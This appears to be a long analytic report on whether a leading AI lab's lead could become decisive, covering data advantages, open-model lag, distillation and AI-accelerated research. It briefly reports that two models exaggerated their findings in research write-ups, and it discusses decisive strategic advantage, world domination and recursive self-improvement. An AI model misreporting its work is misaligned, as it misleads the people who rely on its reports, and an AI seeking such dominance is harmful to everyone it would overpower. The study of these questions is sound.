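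Conversations with a chatbot ought to be more useful for improving a chatbot, and OpenAI had far more of them than its rivals. The ruling includes OpenAI's estimate that in December 2024 its own products had about 85% of the US market, Gemini 7% and Anthropic's Claude 3%. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT was receiving 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta's assistant over 200 million and the Gemini app about 140 million. The ranking of models on the Artificial Analysis index does not match these volumes. Anthropic is first despite its small market share, and Meta is well behind Google even though its assistant was receiving more queries than the Gemini app.

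This is good evidence against a loop based on chatbot conversations, but not against every loop. The market shares leave out much of the business use of these models, where Anthropic was stronger, especially in programming. Anthropic's customers may have produced fewer but more useful records than ChatGPT's users.

### The data developers want now

Developers disclose little about what they train on, so any account of which data matters most in 2026 is partly guesswork. Four kinds of data seem to matter more than search logs or social media posts.

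Records of agents at work are the closest equivalent to Google's click data. When a programmer rejects an agent's change to a file and explains why, the company that built the agent gets a correction on a real task. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. The change did not cover business customers, whose work is probably the most useful for training.

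Customers' private code shows how large systems work and how engineers repair them, which a model can't fully learn from public examples. But the code belongs to the customers, and business contracts often forbid the AI developer to train on it, so an incumbent can store an enormous amount of code without being free to use it.

Expert-written tasks are easier to obtain, because specialist firms sell them to several developers at once. Lawyers, doctors or programmers write each problem together with an answer or a marking scheme. Meta paid about $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers. Google and OpenAI reportedly switched to other suppliers, and both are still ahead of Meta.

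Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, may be the best substitute for data from users. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematics or programming problem many times, then train it on the attempts that a computer marks as correct. DeepSeek used a similar method for R1-Zero, described in January 2025. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without any worked examples from people at that stage. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of one that already has users, a method called distillation.

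Synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check, as when tests can show whether a program works. It may take years to learn whether a business plan was any good, and only the people who used it will know. If a data feedback loop does take hold in AI, it will probably be in work like this, where answers are hard to check. In other work, a developer with enough compute can generate much of the data it lacks.

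### What Google has to share

In 2024, Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying phone makers, browser developers and others for exclusive placement, which covered about half of all US queries. When he ruled on remedies in September 2025, he had to decide for each dataset whether sharing it would help restore competition. He treated some of the data as something Google had gained through those deals.

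| Google's data | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and clicks behind two of its search systems | Share at least twice | Google's deals kept rivals from collecting enough of their own |
| Addresses of web pages it has collected, with dates and spam scores | Share once | Helps rivals build an index that can answer rare queries |
| Its database of facts about people, places and things | Google keeps it | Does not come directly from user data |
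| Data on search advertising | Google keeps it | Request too broad, with too little evidence that sharing would help competition |
| User data for training its AI models | Google keeps it | No evidence that it gave Google's AI products an edge |

The same judge concluded that the same company's user data shut out rivals in search but not in AI. As part of his reasoning, he accepted that a small search engine given more data would improve faster and faster until diminishing returns set in. Witnesses also described an "80-20 problem": a new firm can fairly quickly build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the other 20% need obscure pages that are hard to find. So a newcomer can be stuck too small for the loop to help it, even though the leader gains little from growing further.

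Google's data still matters to AI companies after training. Chatbots now look up recent web pages before answering, and Mehta found that the size of Google's index gives Google a key advantage over products such as ChatGPT. He therefore allowed AI companies to apply for the data if they plan to compete in or with search. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, December 2025) named OpenAI among the firms that would have no trouble renewing their eligibility each year. Courthouse News reported that recipients get the data under a licence that restricts how they may use it.

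The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, warned that Mehta's order narrowed the government's proposals so much that they might have little effect, and noted that Google's index seems to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's. Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* is more hopeful about the six years the order lasts, but suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to weaken Google's position in search without such help.

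There are no results yet to settle the matter. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta refused in May to suspend the order during Google's appeal, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do. The government is appealing too (U.S. Department of Justice, *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal*, 2026), and the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

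The European Union went further in July 2026, when it required Google to open its services to OpenAI and other competitors, according to Gulf Times' *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that search engines and chatbots will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of the unique queries, which a small rival is least likely to see for itself. The European requirement should test the feedback loop better than the American order, because rivals will receive a continuing supply of data instead of a few samples.

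## How quickly rivals and open models catch up

A leader with more money, chips or data than anyone else could still lose its advantage within months if others can copy what it does. Open-weight models show most clearly how long copying takes, because outsiders can test them and their release dates are public. Their lag behind closed models is also roughly how long it takes for a closed firm's abilities to become available to anyone with enough hardware.

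### Months behind and points behind

Suppose the best closed model scores 158 on an index and the best open-weight model scores 150. The score gap is 8 points, and the lag is the time since a closed model first scored 150, say four months. On a graph of scores over time, Epoch AI calls the gap vertical and the lag horizontal.

The gap in score can grow even if the lag stays the same. If closed models improve by two points a month, a rival four months behind trails by 8 points. At four points a month, it trails by 16. The same applies to the length of task a model can handle, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a supporter of open software, puts the lag at about 4.4 months and finds that closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5),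 or about 1.7, times as long as open ones. If the doubling took half the time and the lag didn't change, the tasks would be about three times as long.

Epoch's October 2025 analysis found that since January 2023, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), or about 7 points on Epoch's index. At times there was no gap. In mid-2024, for example, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

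In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points so far that year. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of simulated reruns of the index. When the researchers required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The increase from the earlier estimate of three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier estimate's uncertainty interval already included four months and the method had changed.

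The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. Amazon's model was much further behind at release than Moonshot's, even though Amazon has far more computing power.

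### Tests that show a longer lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a multi-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

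Other estimates for cyber fall in the same range. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the lag in its title for GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. Open models have also lagged outside cyber, trailing by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

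Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, posted on an online forum, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on published questions, or on close imitations of them, and labs that need good scores to attract funding have a reason to do so.

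Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models differ by months. Its developer, Zhipu, placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released two months earlier, and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on a public set of science questions, where both scored 91%, but it scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61% on an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

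The private results have problems too. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. According to the forum analysis, OpenAI also had access to one of the supposedly private tests. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is. Still, the difference is large enough that four months looks optimistic for work that doesn't resemble a published test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for a single model, though the same model was only five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks.

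### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. American officials had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The release started a dispute about whether governments should restrict open weights.

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 divides most of them into 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 groups for each piece of text, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time. This makes the model much cheaper to run than its size suggests, though Moonshot still recommends at least 64 AI chips. Moonshot released the weights later, on 27 July, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

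Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) compares the model with the two strongest closed models then on sale. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a computer's command line) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
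| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

K3 beat both rivals on two of the eight coding tests Moonshot listed. On professional work it scored 92 Elo points below Fable 5, which by the usual formula means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, but it wrote that K3 trailed both rivals overall and that users would notice the difference.

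K3 did much worse at cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together on 41 security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. The most valuable result for an attacker there is making the browser run any code the attacker likes. The most capable closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. In an attack on AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. A gap of a few points on an index can hide a difference like this, because a model gets credit for the early stages of an attack even if it never takes over the machine.

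Estimates of K3's overall lag range from three to six months. Raschka gives 95 days, the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to 27 July. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and added that "the months are denser now" because closed models were improving faster than before.

Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, can do some of what K3 could not. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had started selling K3.1 Pro in October, so it lagged Mythos 5 by about four months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same while both sides improved.

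### How followers learn what leaders know

Matching a leading model seems to take much less computing than building it first. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It estimates that Musk's xAI used 86 times as many for Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, yet K2.5 scored slightly better. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is five times too high, Moonshot used about a seventeenth as much computing as xAI.

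Published research accounts for some of this saving. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, worked through problems at length before answering. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major lab was already publishing research on giving models more time to think by then. Followers publish too. Moonshot, for example, released a technical report and some of its training tools along with K3's weights. But papers and reports usually leave out the training data. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined disclosed its full data recipe.

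Staff who change labs bring knowledge that published papers omit, including which expensive experiments failed. Sutskever worked at Google before he co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Nobody has a good way to measure how many months such moves save rivals.

Theft could be faster than any of these. A rival that stole a model's weights would have the model at once, if it had the hardware to run it. Stolen plans help less, because the thief still has to build what they describe. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese firms. Undetected thefts aren't counted, so their effect on how quickly rivals catch up is unknown.

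Rivals can also make the same discovery independently, and knowing that an approach works helps them. The release of o1-preview showed other labs that training a model to reason was worth the money. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later. DeepSeek got much of the improvement by rewarding correct answers, which didn't require knowing how OpenAI had trained o1-preview.

### Distillation

A lab can distill a closed model by sending a large number of questions through the ordinary paid service and training its own model on the answers. It doesn't need the closed model's weights or original training data. This can save the lab much of the work of figuring out what a good answer looks like, but it still needs a capable model to start from, and it can copy only the answers the service gives.

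In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. The Decoder argued that K3's poor cyber results supported the allegation. The argument has some merit, because companies put safeguards against dangerous requests on the models they sell, so a distiller would collect few examples of working attacks. CAISI and AISI, by contrast, had tested the American models with some of those safeguards switched off. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on cyber, and a developer that could only copy would have had trouble producing K3.1 Pro three months later.

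Distillation from Anthropic can't explain all of K3's performance. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and K3 beat it on several tests. Moonshot also says changes to the design, training methods and data let K3 get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as its predecessor, K2. Answers copied from Anthropic's models might have improved the data, but Moonshot would still have had to get the design some other way.

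Nathan Lambert thinks that distillation helps Chinese labs with their benchmark scores but is "not a panacea", and that new rules against it would not decide who is ahead (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). No outsider can measure how much distillation contributed to K3, since that would require retraining it without the copied answers.

### Models that nobody outside can test

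All of these measurements count from the day a closed model goes on sale, which can be long after its developer could first use it. The true lag is the measured lag plus the leader's delay between the end of training and release, minus the follower's. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. They put the delay for Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind it, in mid-February 2026. If a follower seems four months behind, but the leader waited 114 days to release its model and the follower waited 30, the true lag is nearly seven months.

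That calculation somewhat overstates the leader's advantage, because developers keep adjusting and testing a model after the main training ends. It may also understate the advantage, because the comparison leaves out models that never go on sale. Epoch warns that closed labs do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. When AISI reported that Moonshot had caught up with Mythos 5, it noted that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's best model.

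Keeping a model inside the company also slows rivals, because they can't train their own models on its outputs. If a leader began waiting a year before each release, its real lead might grow by many months while the measured lag between released models stayed about the same. Measurements of released models are therefore good evidence of how long a company can hold a commercial advantage, but much weaker evidence of what it could do with a model it kept secret.

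The leader earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell, which probably limits how long a company that depends on sales or investors can delay.

### Will the gap narrow or widen?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each starting when a closed lab makes a large advance, and measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of the era. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

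Three eras are a small sample, and the result depends on which model starts each era. The 4.8-month figure is how long an open model took to match Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Matching it took six months, well over half of the 8.5 months. By the time a follower matches the first model of an era, the leaders have also advanced. Cloutier and colleagues admit that they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 outscores it on their own tests.

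Lambert expects American closed labs to "clearly draw ahead", although he is surprised that their much larger supply of computing power hasn't already given them a growing lead. One reason is that training increasingly uses feedback from people doing their jobs with agents, and closed labs have more of those users. The other is that he expects Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effect showing in their models three to nine months later.

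The record so far doesn't settle the disagreement. The forum analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests, but AISI found that it had shrunk on cyber over much of the same period. Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, which counts slightly against Lambert, but the funding problem he raises would not show up in models until 2027. A stable lag could matter more if AI begins to speed up research.

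### Lags among the closed labs

The leading closed labs have been closer to one another than to most open models. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Google passed it 103 days later with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, and Anthropic drew level six days after that with Opus 4.5. OpenAI matched Google's new score in 23 days. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that beat it, and Google passed them both two weeks later. Meta reached roughly the February level in April. The best open model that April, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, less than Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

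Many of these differences are smaller than the index's margin of error. The release schedule also creates lags where there may be no difference in ability, because two equally good labs that take turns releasing models will each appear to be behind for several weeks at a time. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had between them released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025.

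Google fell further behind the frontier after February. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so Google took at most 52 days to match it. On the index Raschka used, which is a different one, Moonshot took 64 days to match Fable 5.1 and publish its own model's weights.

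The leaders had already advanced further. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That was 8 points above Gemini 4 Argon, the same as the average gap between the best closed and best open-weight models from January to May. But by November Google also had Gemini 4 Carbon, which was stronger than Argon.

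## Whether a lead of months could become decisive

The leading AI labs are weeks or months apart. A company that can do in December what its rivals will manage by April has a valuable product, but that lead doesn't give it control over anyone. The third premise therefore requires a reason to think that a few months' lead could matter far more in future than it does now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project would have to be able to overcome every other power, including those with nuclear weapons. If it used this advantage to suppress all rivals, it would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world in which one body makes the decisions at the highest level.

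He argued that whether the front-runner gets such an advantage depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If the takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will probably finish its takeoff before the second begins one. If it lasts decades, rivals can follow closely the whole way. He thought either outcome was possible if it lasts months or a few years.

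A long lead with a revolutionary weapon has not always been decisive. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the Americans had a monopoly for 49 months. They did not dominate the Soviet Union in that time. Whether they could have is debatable, because they had few bombs for much of the period and chose not to attack.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

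The best-known dispute over whether one project could pull far ahead took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thought it could, while the economist Robin Hanson thought the gains would spread across many firms and countries. People still call the outcome Yudkowsky expected "foom".

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design also becomes better at making the next improvement. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes fewer than one more to split, on average, and grows if it causes more than one. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, that number was 1.0006, and output doubled about every two minutes. A tiny change in how much each improvement helps the next can therefore determine whether an AI's progress dies out or accelerates rapidly. He also noted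 that humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees, though human brains are only three or four times as large and have much the same layout. He expected one project to cross the threshold first. Its rivals would have little to copy, because it would keep its work to itself and parts of one AI might be useless inside another.

Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements made in many places, and that no single team ever has enough of them to get far ahead of everyone else. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that it plans to take over most of the world's industries within weeks. He thought nobody would believe its business plan, and asked why a similar plan should be more believable when the tool was an AI. His real example was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which in the 1960s built computer tools partly to make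 its own staff better at building tools. The laboratory invented much of what later became the personal computer, but other companies copied its ideas and made the money. Hanson also expected AI to need an enormous stock of knowledge that would be expensive to collect and easy to trade.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described the industry that arose. Yudkowsky was closer on method, since general learning algorithms beat the hand-entered knowledge that Hanson favoured. Hanson has so far been closer on the distribution of power, because frontier AI turned out to be hugely expensive and several labs built it within months of each other. But they disagreed mainly about what happens once AI does a large part of AI research, and until about 2025 AI was not good enough at research to test this. Naam (2026) still takes the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

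### A four-month lead when the leader speeds up

In AI research, people and models come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. If AI agents do more of this work, the lab finds improvements sooner and its next model is a better researcher. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, although people still choose most of the goals and check much of the work.

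Suppose that two labs progress at the same pace and one is four months ahead. The capability gap between them is 4, measured in months of progress at that original pace. The leader then builds a model good enough to automate much of its research, which multiplies its pace by *s*. The follower needs another four months to build an equally good model. By then the gap has grown to 4*s*, which is 8 if *s* is 2 and 40 if *s* is 10.

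From that point the follower speeds up by the same factor.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap if *s* = 2 | Gap if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 4 (follower speeds up too) | 8 | 40 |
| 8 | 8 | 40 |

The follower is four months behind in both the first and last rows, but the capability gap at any moment is now *s* times larger. A gap of 40 is roughly the difference in capability between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the models of July 2026.

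This assumes a single jump in pace. If better models keep raising the pace, the gap in progress can keep growing even though the lag in time stays the same. Suppose the pace doubles each time a lab completes twelve months' worth of progress. The leader takes twelve months to complete the first stretch, six for the second, three for the third and one and a half for the fourth. After 22.5 months it has made 48 months of progress, while a follower four months behind on the same path has made 26, so the gap has grown from 4 months of progress to 22.

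If that pattern continued, the leader's progress would become infinite in month 24, so something has to break it. Chips or electricity might run out, or the remaining problems might become too hard. If the leader stalled at such a limit, the follower would catch up four months later. The leader would have only those four months to use its advantage, and whether that is decisive depends on how much more capable its AI is than everyone else's during that time.

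### How much faster researchers would have to be

A tenfold pace is much harder to reach than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works out what even a doubling requires. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but took no part in the METR study she discusses.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which let a lab get more out of the same hardware. AI researchers speed up only the methods. If better methods normally account for between half and two-thirds of progress, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra gives this range but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

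Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. To make discoveries two to three times as fast without extra compute, a lab would need the equivalent of four to nine times as much research labour. She raises this to about ten times, because a lab that works faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain from internal models at about twelve times.

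On the same assumptions, and without allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a tenfold overall pace would need methods to improve 14.5 to 19 times as fast, which would take about 210 to 360 times the research labour. That is far more than twelve times, but it isn't impossible, because a lab can run many more copies of an AI than it could hire people. A lab could also reach that pace with more compute for experiments, though installing it takes money and time.

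The square root may overstate the gain. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half choosing problems and interpreting results, and each half is useless without the other. Even if agents made coding instant, she could only double her output, by spending the whole week on the rest. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, has modelled Anthropic's gains with such bottlenecks in mind, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

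If Cotra's model is right, however, today's doubling could be followed by further gains. She thinks a reasonable default is that better models will keep speeding up the researchers who build their successors. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This depends on the assumption that the gains from each model will keep outpacing the growing difficulty of the work.

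### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

So far the follower has had to build its own automated researcher. If the leader sold its own to the follower instead, both labs would speed up at the same time. The gap in capability would stay at 4, and the lag would fall to 4/*s* months, or two months if *s* is 2. A company that sells its best model for programming and research therefore speeds up its competitors, unless it forbids them to use the model and can enforce the ban.

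Secrecy helps a leader stay ahead, because it can keep its best research model for internal use and release a weaker one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies also use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. That number is rough, but if it is even close, a rival with access to the same model could still get much less research out of it.

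Profit helps the leader if it spends the money on experiments. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a lab with four times the experimental compute of an otherwise equal rival makes discoveries twice as fast. Buying scarce chips also leaves fewer for the rival. If this let a leader that started four months ahead keep an overall pace twice the follower's for a full year, it would finish the year 16 months ahead, since the follower would need that long to reach the same level at its slower pace. A sustained advantage like this is more dangerous than a one-off speed-up that everyone eventually shares, and it is the case in which an incumbent's money matters most.

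A merger of labs would have a similar effect. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) what would happen if the American labs pooled their compute under one organisation. The combined project might extend its lead over China, but it might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might pool its own labs in response. The American project would probably be harder to steal from, but thieves would have more reason to try. Forethought does not confidently estimate the net effect on the lead. Theft matters especially when AI is speeding up AI research, because a thief who took the weights of an automated researcher would get the future speed-up as well as the current model.

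Ordinary imitation should also shorten the lag. If the leader's AI can find a better training method with few resources, a follower's AI has a fair chance of finding it too. Experimental bottlenecks also help followers, because better researchers give the leader less of an advantage when both labs have to wait a month for a training run to finish.

### The measurements of autumn 2026

METR has made the closest study of a lab speeding itself up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

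METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public measurement is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

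The cause of the speedup is less certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Nobody can check this guess by rerunning the year at Anthropic without AI, and the company withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

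Still, the finding surprised some careful people, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also says someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph.

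Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall pace rather than on what it had seen from current models.

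OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks assigned by staff without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The tasks differed between the two months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

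With agents succeeding at 46% of tasks, people still have plenty to do. If a project required three such tasks in a row and success on each was independent, agents would finish it unaided about 10% of the time, up from about 1% in March. Success also varies widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in serving models.

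OpenAI's other figures mostly measure how much its researchers use agents. On an average day, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, an elevenfold increase. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, though, and people who enjoy a tool may overrate it. Interviewees also complained about the agents' judgement. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents have begun to contribute to the ideas as well as the engineering.

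Anthropic's internal measure has risen even faster. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) released with that model. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had also kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon did score above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

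On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He and the October report can both be right. The article uses the term for any AI help in designing, training and debugging later models, and such help could be important even if it only keeps progress on its old trend. The situation may also have changed in the few weeks between the two accounts. But the October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement, while the interview is an executive talking about his products.

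Epoch AI tested the hardest part of AI research, having a good new idea. Its researchers asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars of computing for experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models exaggerated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully match it.

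The test covers a single method, chosen because it had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably also have failed to match it, so the test compares the models with a successful team rather than an average one. The result is evidence against the idea that these models could have run a lab on their own. It is much weaker evidence about whether they make a lab's staff faster, since a researcher can supply the idea and let agents do the other nine-tenths of the work. Epoch also tried six models on eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart's summary is that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation.

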